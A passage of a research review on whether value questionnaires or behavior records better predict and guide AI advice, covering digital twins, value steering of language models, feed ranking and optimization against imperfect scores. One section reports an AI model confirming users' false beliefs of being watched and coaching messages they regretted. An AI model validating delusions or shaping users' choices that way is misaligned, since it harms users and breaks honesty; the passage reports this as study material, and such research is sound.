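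The best correlation in the German study was .59, compared with .20 in the new studies by Peng and colleagues. The gap fits the idea that past answers predict less well when the new questions are less similar to the old ones, but it doesn't prove it. The German panel covers topics such as work and households, which are probably easier to predict than reactions to a new experiment.

A well-chosen summary sometimes gives more accurate predictions than the full record. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model sort the answers of 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 data into three parts: their background, how they make decisions, and what they want. Predictions from this structured profile were 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the full set of answers. Most of the gain came from the part about what people want, which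 mainly improved predictions of purchases.

The part of the profile about what people want covered budgets, attitudes to risk, and earlier answers about what they would pay. The researchers put the value questionnaires in the background part, which every version of the profile included. The study therefore can't show what the questionnaires contributed, so its result isn't clear support for values.

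The same team got a larger gain by selecting answers for one task. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) looked for the attitudes that best explained the purchase decisions of 20 people. They settled on two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and measured them with seven survey questions. For 30 new people and 20 new products, predictions based on these seven answers and a rule for applying them were about 62 percent accurate. Predictions based on the full record were 56 to 57 percent accurate, and people matched their own earlier answers 85 percent of the time.

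This is probably the most encouraging result for construct-level targets, since two constructs did better than hundreds of answers. But the researchers learned the rule from other people's purchases, and the model with the full record did not have that data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better information from that of extra training. The constructs were also specific to shopping, so the result supports measuring what is relevant to a decision more than measuring a general value profile.

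None of these studies compares a value questionnaire alone with a record of choices. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) comes close to isolating the questionnaire. It induces values in language models, measures them with a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and examines how they relate to answers about donations, a charity game and everyday behavior. But it compares simulated populations with human ones and doesn't test predictions against what particular people did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected questionnaires and demographics from 959 Americans, but the profiles contain no record of those people's choices.

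### When each source should win

Without a direct test, we can still work out what the answer depends on. The earlier formula for averaging acts also applies to records if we replace *r* with *c*, the correlation between each recorded act and the new act we want to predict. This correlation equals ρ, the correlation between any two recorded acts, if the new act is in the same domain, and is lower if it is in another. In the earlier illustration, ρ was .20 and a value score correlated at .15 with any single act. With those numbers, *c* across two domains is .15 × .15, or about .02, if the value is the only thing that connects them. If income, personality and other causes connect them too, *c* might be .10.

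| Basis of the prediction | Same domain | New domain, connected only by the value | New domain, connected by other causes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recorded act | .20 | .02 | .10 |
| 10 recorded acts | .38 | .04 | .19 |
| 50 recorded acts | .43 | .05 | .22 |
| Unlimited acts | .45 | .05 | .22 |
| Value score | .15 | .15 | .15 |

In a familiar domain, a single recorded act predicts behavior better than the value score does. In a new domain, the score predicts better than even an unlimited record if only the value connects the two domains, because the record mostly reflects causes that don't carry over. With enough acts, the record's correlation with behavior in the new domain approaches *c*/√ρ, so the record can predict better than the score only if *c* is greater than .15 × √.20, or about .07.

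Noise in the questionnaire reduces the score's advantage over the record. If the questionnaire has reliability *R*, the value itself correlates more strongly with behavior than the scores do, and *c* in the middle column rises to .15²/*R*. The record could then predict behavior better than the score if *R* were below .15/√.20, or about .34. The reliability of Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire averages .57, so with these numbers the score would still predict better.

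The calculation treats the record as a simple average from one domain, but a record from many domains would make the person's values easier to infer. It also assumes that the system can correctly apply the value in the new domain, even though it has no data from that domain.

The evidence for the first column is strong. Past ratings predict behavior better than written profiles made from them, past selections predict it better than stated preferences, and the earlier results on habits support the same conclusion. The other two columns are conjecture, because nobody has measured *c* across a range of domains.

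In Hanel and colleagues' Cardiff data, the importance students gave to justice and equality predicted whether they shared points evenly with a stranger (a correlation of .24) better than their own reports of everyday helping did. This value was the strongest predictor of the 19 measured, and picking it afterward inflates the result, but chance alone would typically make the largest of 19 correlations only about .14 in a sample of that size. The finding is still only suggestive, because it comes from a single game played by psychology students.

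### The missing experiment

A decisive test would give the same people a value questionnaire and an equally long set of choices, then predict what they do in a domain that neither covers. For example, participants could complete the 57-item questionnaire and make 57 real choices about food and travel. Months later, researchers could pay the participants and record how much of the payment they give to charity and whether they put some of it into a savings account. The predicted outcomes have to be real acts because the simulations by Park and colleagues predicted survey answers well but game choices badly.

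The same language model should make all the predictions, given the questionnaire, the record of choices, both, demographics alone, or no information about the person. It should see no examples of other people's donations or savings, because those would make the new domain familiar. It should also predict further choices about food and travel. The defenders of values expect the questionnaire to predict these familiar choices less accurately than the record does, but to predict donations and savings more accurately. If the record predicted both more accurately, their main argument against relying on choices would fail.

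Models do badly with long profiles and with raw records, so each source should appear both in its original form and as a summary. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) gives the model a summary of a person's past answers plus the answers most closely related to the question, and that arrangement would work here.

The researchers should judge the predictions by their correlation with behavior across people, since accuracy scores were nearly the same with 500 answers as with none. If the true correlations were .15 for the questionnaire and .05 for the record, and the two sets of predictions were nearly unrelated, the study would need about 1,600 people, fewer than Toubia and colleagues recruited, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

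Researchers could run a rough version now with public data. The Twin-2K-500 questions include 46 about values, covering independence and ambition, care for others, individualism and the environment. They also include more than 46 choices in economic games, lotteries and purchases. Researchers could give a model a person's answers to the 46 value questions or 46 of their choices, then have it predict the 164 later outcomes. This would be the first direct comparison of the two sources at equal length. Many of those outcomes are attitudes or intentions, which favors the value questions, so the result would be more informative if the choices predicted better.

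## Steering AI models toward a value profile

Researchers can test whether a model follows a value profile by giving it the profile and checking whether its answers change in the direction the profile implies. This doesn't require any data on users' behavior. The most thorough attempt is by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who gave language models real people's questionnaire scores and had the models write personal advice.

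### Choosing which values to apply

Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 profiles for testing from the questionnaires of 959 Americans. They chose profiles that differed as much as possible, and each of the 19 values was the top value in eight of them. The test therefore covers unusual people well, but its averages don't describe a typical American user.

They also needed situations in which values conflict, so they had language models write 1,501 requests for advice. Each involves two values from different parts of the circle and two defensible courses of action. In one, someone has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. But three older neighbors rely on this person for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help in the evenings.

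Most of a user's 19 values have little to do with any one request, so a language model first rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies each rating by the user's centered score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. Researchers have also used this kind of relevance labeling to re-rank social media feeds.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh work through the residency request for a user who strongly prioritizes achievement, self-direction and power over resources, and moderately prioritizes dependability. The numbers below are invented to fit that description:

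| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the request | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Self-direction (action) | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Power over resources | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The system picks achievement and self-direction, as it did in the study. Power over resources is the user's most important value, but the system leaves it out because it's only partly relevant. The system also picks up to two relevant values that the user rates below their own average and instructs the model to give them lower priority. Here, societal security is the only such value.

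Dependability drops out, although it's central to the request and this user cares about it more than about most things. Value scores are noisy enough that the user could have rated two of the three achievement questions one point lower. Dependability would then have replaced achievement, and the model might have given different advice.

Taken literally, the formula also ranks irrelevant values above relevant ones that the user rates below average, because an irrelevant value always gets a product of 0. If a request involved only values the user rated below average, the formula would pick values unrelated to the request. A developer could easily fix this by considering only relevant values.

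The relevance ratings would be harder to fix because they are the same for every user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one situation may involve different values for different people. The ratings also leave out people's beliefs about which act serves a value. In the experiment by Ponizovskiy and colleagues, those beliefs reversed the effect of equality on hiring.

### How closely the advice followed the profile

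Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of applying the two selected values. The simplest was to name and define them in the prompt. The second, activation steering, changes the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The researchers ran the model on pairs of responses, one expressing a value and one not, and found the direction in which these numbers differed. Adding that direction while the model writes pushes its answer toward the value. The third was fine-tuning, in which they trained a small set of extra weights for each value on similar pairs, making the response that expressed the value more likely.

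They then had GPT-4o-mini rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. Their main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores, across the values relevant to the request. A second model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the reasoning supported the recommendation.

| Information or method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Quality of reasoning (Llama) |
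|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 | .10 | .06 | 4.0 |
| Demographics | .13 | .08 | .07 | 4.0 |
| Full value profile | .29 | .40 | .21 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | .37 | .54 | .35 | 3.8 |
| The same prompt with activation steering | .48 | .54 | – | 3.2 |
| The same prompt with fine-tuning | .52 | .59 | – | 3.4 |

Telling the model a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics made almost no difference. The full profile helped, and the selected values helped more. For Qwen, which was better at following the prompt, activation steering added nothing and fine-tuning added little.

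Suppose six values are relevant to a request, and a response expresses the user's top two strongly, the middle two moderately, and the bottom two weakly, with no difference within each pair. Its rank correlation with the user's own order would be .96, well above .52. Noise in the ratings lowers every figure in the table, but even the best method probably produced advice that fell well short of matching the profile.

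Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage over the full profile to concentrating on the values that matter for the request. But when they removed the instruction about lower-priority values in a follow-up test, the correlation for Llama fell from .36 to .30, about the same as with the full profile. Naming two relevant values therefore isn't enough, and the prompt must also identify which relevant values the user cares less about.

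The methods worked least well for people who put self-enhancement first. When Gemini's prompt included the selected values, the correlation was .26 for users whose top value was dominance and .42 for those who most valued equality and justice for all. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models did worse for the first group because they are trained to give kind and cautious answers.

In the residency example, the model advised staying home without the profile, but every method that used the profile favored the residency. On average, though, human readers saw only a small difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate responses written with and without the selected values in the prompt. Including the values raised ratings of the targeted values by about 0.19 on the six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding.

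A rank correlation can rise sharply even when the text changes little, because a small shift can move one value above another. The readers didn't rate the values in the fine-tuned model's advice, where the difference may be easier to see. In a separate study, people rated the fine-tuned model's reasoning at 3.88 and the ordinary model's at 4.10, a smaller drop than in the automatic judge's scores.

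These studies measured the values expressed in the advice but didn't check whether users would have taken it or been glad they did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask users whether a response reflected their values, because people might simply prefer better-written answers. That precaution is sensible, but a model could still score well by recommending the residency to someone who would never leave their sister.

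The fine-tuned model was tested on new requests, but the same process had generated them from the same pairs of values as the training requests. It's also unclear how often users would benefit. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values. Other conflicts may come up later in a conversation or in requests for practical help.

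### Models prompted with one value

*Teaching Values to Machines* tests a simpler form of steering, one value at a time. Its prompts begin with sentences like "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and add a short definition. The researchers gave these prompts to seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, and had them complete Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and several measures of behavior.

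They then combined the answers into simulated populations. In one version, each value's share of the population matched the share of real people for whom that value is dominant. Answers from an unprompted model represented the 53 percent of people with no dominant value. When the researchers mapped the correlations between values in this population, all seven models produced a circle. Their similarity to the human circle ranged from .77 to .88, where 1 means the two maps are identical apart from position, size and rotation.

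This shows that the models know which values go together, but they could have learned that from the meanings of the words or from psychology texts. The correlations between values and behavior are a harder test, because the prompts don't mention most of the behaviors. For each measure, the researchers compared the models' pattern of correlations with the pattern in published human studies:

| Measure | People in the human studies | Average match across seven models |
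|---|---|---|
| Choice in a charity game | 46 | .78 |
| Everyday behaviors | 1,857 | .73 |
| Big Five personality traits | 246 | .64 |
| Willingness to donate to various causes | 1,318 | .45 |
| Helping and sharing | 585 | .39 |

The match can be high even if assigned values predict the models' behavior much more strongly than people's values predict theirs. Suppose three values correlate with helping at .1, .2 and .3 among people and at .3, .6 and .9 among models. The correlation between the two sets is 1, even though each value's correlation with helping is three times as large among the models. Real people's values predict their behavior weakly, so a simulated population could reproduce the right pattern and still exaggerate how closely people's behavior follows their values.

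Some of the human data are also limited. The best match is for the charity game, but the human results come from 46 business students in Israel. Each could keep 15 shekels or have a partner receive 15 and a charity receive another 15. The model had no money to lose in this game, which is still the only measure that resembles a decision, since the other four rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

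When the researchers replaced the value description with a completed values questionnaire, the average match fell from .59 to .42. The effect varied widely between models. The match for Qwen3 235B dropped from .56 to .17, while GPT-OSS 120B did slightly better with the questionnaire than with the description. A developer who has users' raw answers would be wise to turn them into a description, or at least to test whether the model can use them as they are.

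### A model's questionnaire answers and its conduct

Most of this evidence depends on how models describe themselves, which is a poor guide to what they do. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the World Values Survey with their ratings of actions that reflected the same values, and found correlations mostly between .1 and .3. The study used older open models, and changing the order or labels of the answer options could change their survey answers.

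One possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and their answers were highly consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

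Across the 25 models, self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only .09 on average (95 percent confidence interval −.07 to .18), and the highest correlation, for verbosity, was .40. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. People and AI judges agreed reasonably well about how guarded the models were (*r* = .63), so the ratings weren't just noise. Traits like guardedness and verbosity are habits rather than values, but they should be easier for a model to report accurately than its concern for tradition.

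In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that people and language models report with the actions they choose. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The resulting dataset, VALACT-15K, has 15,000 questions that each offer four actions. Ten models and 47 Americans completed the 40-item values questionnaire and then chose actions. Across the ten values, the correlation between a value's importance in the questionnaire and how often they chose the matching actions was .41 for people and .32 for models.

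The .41 and the value-behavior correlations of .31 to .48 in the four-country study measure different things. The earlier correlations are across people, and measure whether those who care more about security act more cautiously than others. Huang and colleagues correlated value profiles, so their figure measures whether the values with the highest scores were also the ones that participants chose most often.

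People might all rate benevolence above security but choose the cautious option more often because it is usually the most sensible. Their value profiles would then not match the profiles of their choices well. The correlation across people would still be high if those who care most about security chose the cautious option most often.

Each correlation also rests on only ten values, so a correlation of .41 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −.3 to .8. The study therefore can't show that models are less consistent than people, or even that either group is very inconsistent.

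Every pair of models agreed almost perfectly in their choices (.99 or higher), and the models' average choices correlated at .99 with people's. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that training has given models the same values, but the actions written for some values may simply have been better advice. In one question, a separated parent is upset that their son will meet his father's new partner. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, and another is to meet the father and clarify what they had agreed. Most people would probably recommend the meeting whatever their values.

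Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked the values of eight open models by calculating how likely each model was to produce particular responses, rather than asking it to choose between them. They used 104 real requests, each with five possible responses that earlier research had linked to values through the ratings of 681 people. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values (an average correlation of .74), but each correlated only about .3 with the ranking from the responses.

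Song and colleagues think part of the reason is that the models could recognize what the questionnaires measured. A model that recognizes an item about kindness can give the answer its training favors, whether or not it writes kind responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' accuracy at recognizing the value or trait behind a questionnaire item averaged .69 to .83, depending on the questionnaire, compared with .09 for the realistic responses. Rewriting the questionnaires in less obvious language made the models' answers to personality items less consistent. The effect on value items was weaker and less certain.

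The method is limited because measuring the probability a model gives a fixed response isn't the same as observing what it writes freely. But people's questionnaire answers did predict which of these responses they identified with, so the responses can't be the only problem.

### Why steering can work when the questionnaire fails

Questionnaire studies mostly test whether a model's description of itself matches what it does. To test steering, researchers have to compare what the model does before and after they give it a value profile. If a model rates itself as highly benevolent whatever the prompt, its questionnaire scores will be useless, but the profile may still change its advice.

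In another experiment, Huang and colleagues told four models to act as a person who strongly held a certain value. When the models only had to identify the action that matched a value, their average accuracy was 89 percent. Acting as the person lowered accuracy somewhat, with the largest average drop, 3.9 percent, for Gemini. The four models therefore still chose the matching action in roughly 85 percent of cases or more, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test was easy, because GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had written the actions to fit the values and were among the models tested. But the results show that models with unreliable questionnaire scores can follow an explicit value.

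Song and colleagues also report a result that is more worrying for steering. When they told models to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, education or political leaning, the models' questionnaire answers shifted much as real people's values differ between these groups. On the longer questionnaire, the average similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences was .60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The likelihoods of the realistic responses also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the human differences (−.03).

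These prompts never named a value, though, so the model had to infer that an 80-year-old might care more about tradition and then apply that. Poole and Jahanbakhsh likewise found that demographics hardly affected the values in a model's advice, but stating the values did change them. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models can at least partly act on values they are told about, but they rarely change their advice based on a description of someone's background.

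The same result weakens the evidence in *Teaching Values to Machines*. If a prompt can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its other responses in the same way, matching answers don't show that the model behaves like someone who holds the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's evidence is stronger because they measured the advice itself.

An AI rater still did most of the measuring. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. The judges' ratings and the models' descriptions may reflect some of the same assumptions about what a good assistant is like. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's AI rater correlated at .48 with human readers' ratings of the same values, which is reasonable for a subjective judgment. But the small change that readers noticed is probably a better guide to what a user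 would experience than the AI rater's scores.

### Changes in other values

Steering a model toward one value may also shift others. Chen and Shen (2026) measured this in *Value Alignment Tax*, using 29,568 actions set in everyday scenes from 12 countries. They steered four models by showing them two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently favored or rejected a value. They tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, stimulation and hedonism. The models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering.

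Steering had very uneven effects. On a scale from −1 to 1, eight examples moved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by .83 in the intended direction on hedonism. The examples meant to weaken stimulation in GPT-4o-mini strengthened it instead every time, by .11 to .18.

To measure side effects, Chen and Shen calculated how much each value shifted in each scene and then correlated the shifts between values. If security and tradition rise in the same scenes, they count as coupled, and the "tax" summarizes all these correlations. With prompting, the tax ranged from .09 to .15. On any natural reading of the formula, the typical correlation between two values' shifts was no higher than that, so the values moved mostly independently. This is encouraging for Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose activation steering and fine-tuning both add a separate adjustment for each selected value, on the assumption that the adjustments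 don't interfere with each other.

But the tax can miss an important kind of side effect. If steering toward security reduced the weight a model gives excitement by the same amount in every scene, the shifts wouldn't be correlated and the tax would be zero. Chen and Shen calculate average shifts separately, and a developer would need to check those too.

The tax also penalizes all coupling, including coupling that Schwartz's theory predicts. For example, a model that treats security and stimulation as opposites may be representing people accurately. A full value profile makes it clearer what counts as an error, because it specifies how much each of the other values should matter.

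Poole and Jahanbakhsh's human readers saw no spillover from prompting. Their ratings of other relevant values rose by 0.01, and their ratings of irrelevant ones didn't change. Fine-tuning may be riskier. Chen and Shen fine-tuned a small Qwen model in two ways to weaken its power value. Training it to prefer one response over another, the method Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, moved power by up to .125 in the intended direction, with a tax of .12 to .16. Training it only to imitate good examples had a slightly lower tax (.10 to .13) but hardly moved power. Liu and colleagues also found that training on one value changed how models treated other values.

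### Profiles that lead to harm

Following a value profile accurately can cause harm. Chen and Shen cite *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuning models on values can amplify harmful behavior. One possible reason is that Schwartz's values are meant to describe what people care about, not what they should care about, and some people care strongly about controlling others. If a manager who values dominance most asks how to handle a difficult employee, a model that follows the manager's profile closely might recommend intimidation.

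The poor results for dominance are hard to interpret because some of the shortfall is unfair to users who only want to lead a team, but some may come from the training that stops models from helping people bully each other. Developers could not tell from a higher correlation with the profile whether a model had become fairer to these users or more willing to help with bullying, so they would have to test for harmful advice separately. They would also have to set limits that apply whatever the user's values are.

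Advice tailored to a user's values could give its provider more influence over that user, even if the advice is harmless. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that responses matched to a person's values are likely to be more persuasive, so someone could use the same profiles to manipulate users. They recommend telling users when a system has tailored its advice to their values and letting them withdraw consent.

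## How well a target has to predict behavior

An assistant that follows a user's value profile may keep recommending things the user never does. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the profile is for. Suppose Hannah says that caring for her family matters most to her, but she works late most evenings because her boss schedules calls then, she is used to it, and one more email is easier than stopping. A phone company that wants to forecast her evening calls should rely on her past behavior. An assistant that manages her calendar needs to know which goals she would want it to serve, and it would not help her by learning from the same behavior and booking more evening calls.

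Constraint, habit and temptation can all pull people's acts away from their values, so a low value-behavior correlation doesn't by itself make a score a bad target. Let *q* be the correlation, across people, between a value score and what people would want served. Let *b* be the correlation between what they would want served and what they do. If the score is related to behavior only through what people want, the value-behavior correlation is

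*r* = *q* × *b*

A correlation of *r* = .30 between a values score and behavior could come from a score that measures values accurately (*q* = .90) when values only weakly predict behavior (*b* = .33), or from a poor score when values strongly predict behavior (*q* = .33, *b* = .90). If *r* = *q* × *b*, then *q* must be at least .30, because *b* can't exceed 1. A forecaster needs a high *r*, but an assistant needs a high *q*, and studies of behavior only show the lowest value *q* could have. They can't show even that if people shade their answers about both values and behavior to look caring, because *r* could then be .30 when *q* is zero.

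### Feeds ranked by behavior and by stated wishes

Social media companies have a lot of experience with targets that predict behavior. Their algorithms mostly rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

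Users wanted tweets like the algorithm's choices only slightly more than those in a chronological list (0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded by the behavioral standard even though users barely preferred its choices overall.

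Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a real feed might do better. Still, showing people what they endorse can give them a one-sided view of politics.

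These users judged particular tweets after seeing them, which is quite different from filling in a values questionnaire. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came somewhat closer to testing a general standard. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they ideally would want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first answer and another to predict the second, both from people's reactions to other articles. Then they recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people. This table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model disagreed. All ratings run from 1 to 7:

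| | Article chosen for actual preferences | Article chosen for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterward | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The recommendations that predicted behavior better left people feeling less well off, as the argument for endorsement implies. But someone who says they would ideally read about personal finance may feel obliged to say doing so was worthwhile. Participants answered right after reading, and nobody checked whether their finances improved.

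Both sets of models used the same data on new users, which articles they wanted to read now or save for later, but had learned to predict different things from it. A model can therefore infer people's ideals as well as their temptations from their behavior, if it has learned the connection from people who have stated their ideals. A developer who rejects engagement as a target can still use records of behavior as evidence.

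Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used Schwartz's values directly. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post in a person's own Twitter feed expressed each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6. The system multiplied each rating by a weight for that value and sorted the posts by the total. In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed the 57-item questionnaire and then saw two versions of their feed side by side: Twitter's own, and one that put posts expressing one of their top values first. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rate was 90 percent for feeds ranked by caring but 47 percent for feeds ranked by interpersonal conformity, about what guessing would give.

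In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized the resulting feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who changed more than one. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's order, with a Kendall's tau of .06, so about 53 percent of pairs of posts were in the same order in both.

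Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured whether people could recognize their feed. They did not measure whether the feed benefited people or whether people would keep using it. Someone could recognize that a feed is about tradition and still find it dull. The low tau shows that the two feeds differ, but not which one is better.

The more useful result for alignment is that, among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, weights correlated with questionnaire scores at .39 on average. Both measures are statements of what a person wants, with no temptation or constraint in between, yet they match only moderately. This may be because someone can care a great deal about security without wanting to read about burglaries. The figure may even be too high, because people completed the questionnaire just before setting the sliders and because most people share some priorities. General value scores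 therefore may not do well even when they are judged against what people endorse instead of what they do.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if a system could infer them perfectly. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often when they face a choice. A system that has only the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse.

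One account describes a decision as three steps, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs those evaluations against each other, and then decides. The second step sometimes fails. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better without finding them equal. If the options were equal, an extra hundred dollars for moving would make moving the better option, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal.

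Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. A general assistant faces harder cases, including people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. It could serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but this doesn't help when their values really change, since the new values may be no better informed than the old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an assistant meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, put the user's values ahead of an immediate request in some cases, and refuse to harm others.

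This supports values over choices as a target, but it supports value scores much less. The values in their account are concepts with content, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a score for benevolence doesn't specify what helping someone involves. The same problem appears in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent, but some of these people wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

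Systems based on value scores also tend to add the values up. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' ranking, someone who sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25 treats one point of tradition as worth four points of security in every post. A weighted sum like this is a reward function with 19 named inputs, so it has the same trouble with hard choices as other reward functions. The names do make it easier to inspect and correct. But an assistant advising the would-be emigrant should explain what each option would mean for the values at stake, rather than calculate which option scores highest.

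### How to test endorsement

If no act could count as evidence against a value profile, we couldn't tell whether the questionnaire measures people's values or how they like to present themselves. Suppose Hannah ranks family first but often works late. Her boss may be the reason. But if she also works late when she has no calls, and keeps doing so after she changes jobs, it becomes harder to believe that her family comes first.

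Defenders of the endorsement standard can accept this, because their explanation can be tested. If constraint, habit and temptation cause the gap between values and behavior, the gap should shrink when those obstacles weaken. There is some evidence for this. Elster and Gelfand found that self-transcendence was more closely related to civic and environmental behavior in countries with looser norms. For a developer, measured values must predict something besides more questionnaire answers, but they don't have to predict ordinary behavior well.

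Choices people make after reflection are one candidate for the behavior a target should predict. Researchers could have people consider the consequences and then choose next month's schedule, when they aren't tempted to answer tonight's email. Someone who only wants to look like a devoted parent will probably choose the same schedule as a devoted parent, so the choice should be binding or carry a penalty for reversing it.

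Regret is harder to fake, because people who express it are usually admitting a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for it in real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In about 50 cases, users sent messages to partners or relatives that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the words hadn't been theirs. Such cases were very rare, but conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval in the moment would therefore have been a poor target, because it missed a problem that users' regret revealed.

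People can also fail to feel regret when they should. In another group of about 50 cases, users adopted elaborate false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, after the assistant had confirmed their suspicions. Some lost money or ended relationships, but most kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. Judged by later endorsement, these conversations would count as successes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that measuring satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

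A randomized test would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could give some users advice based on their own value profile and others advice based on a stranger's, without telling anyone which they had received. Users would describe a good outcome beforehand and, a month later, say whether the advice had brought them closer to it. Researchers would also record which decisions users had reversed. Both groups would get equally well-written advice, so writing quality couldn't explain a difference between them. If people did no better with their own profile than with a stranger's, the scores would fail as a target by their defenders' preferred standard.

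### Choosing the best option by an imperfect score

A score has to meet a higher standard when a system optimizes for it than when the system only consults it. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 plans for a user and picks the one that best matches the user's value profile. The relevant correlation is now between the score and the benefit to the user across plans, which is a different quantity from the correlations across people in psychological studies. Suppose this correlation, again written *r*, is .30.

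If benefit rises in a straight line with the score, a plan that scores one standard deviation higher is better by *r* standard deviations on average, where *r* is the correlation between score and benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 plans will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With an *r* of .30, the expected gain from choosing that plan is 2.5 × .30, or .75 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 if the score predicted benefit perfectly. So a weak score can be quite useful, and under these assumptions comparing more plans always increases the expected gain.

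But the relation may bend. A cautious user benefits from a plan that takes some account of safety, and suffers from one that keeps them at home. Suppose the average benefit of a plan with score *s*, compared with a random plan, is

0.3*s* − 0.12(*s*² − 1)

The benefit now peaks at a score of 1.25, and plans that score above about 2.85 are worse than average. Across all plans, the correlation is still .30, because the added term is symmetrical around the average score and so doesn't correlate with plans' scores.

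Some plans may also exploit the score. Suppose the relation is straight again, but one plan in 1,000 mentions safety so often that it scores 5, although it is one standard deviation worse than average for the user. This lowers the correlation only from .30 to .29. Here is the expected benefit of the top-scoring plan in each case, in standard deviations:

| Plans compared | Straight line | Relation bends | One plan in 1,000 exploits the score |
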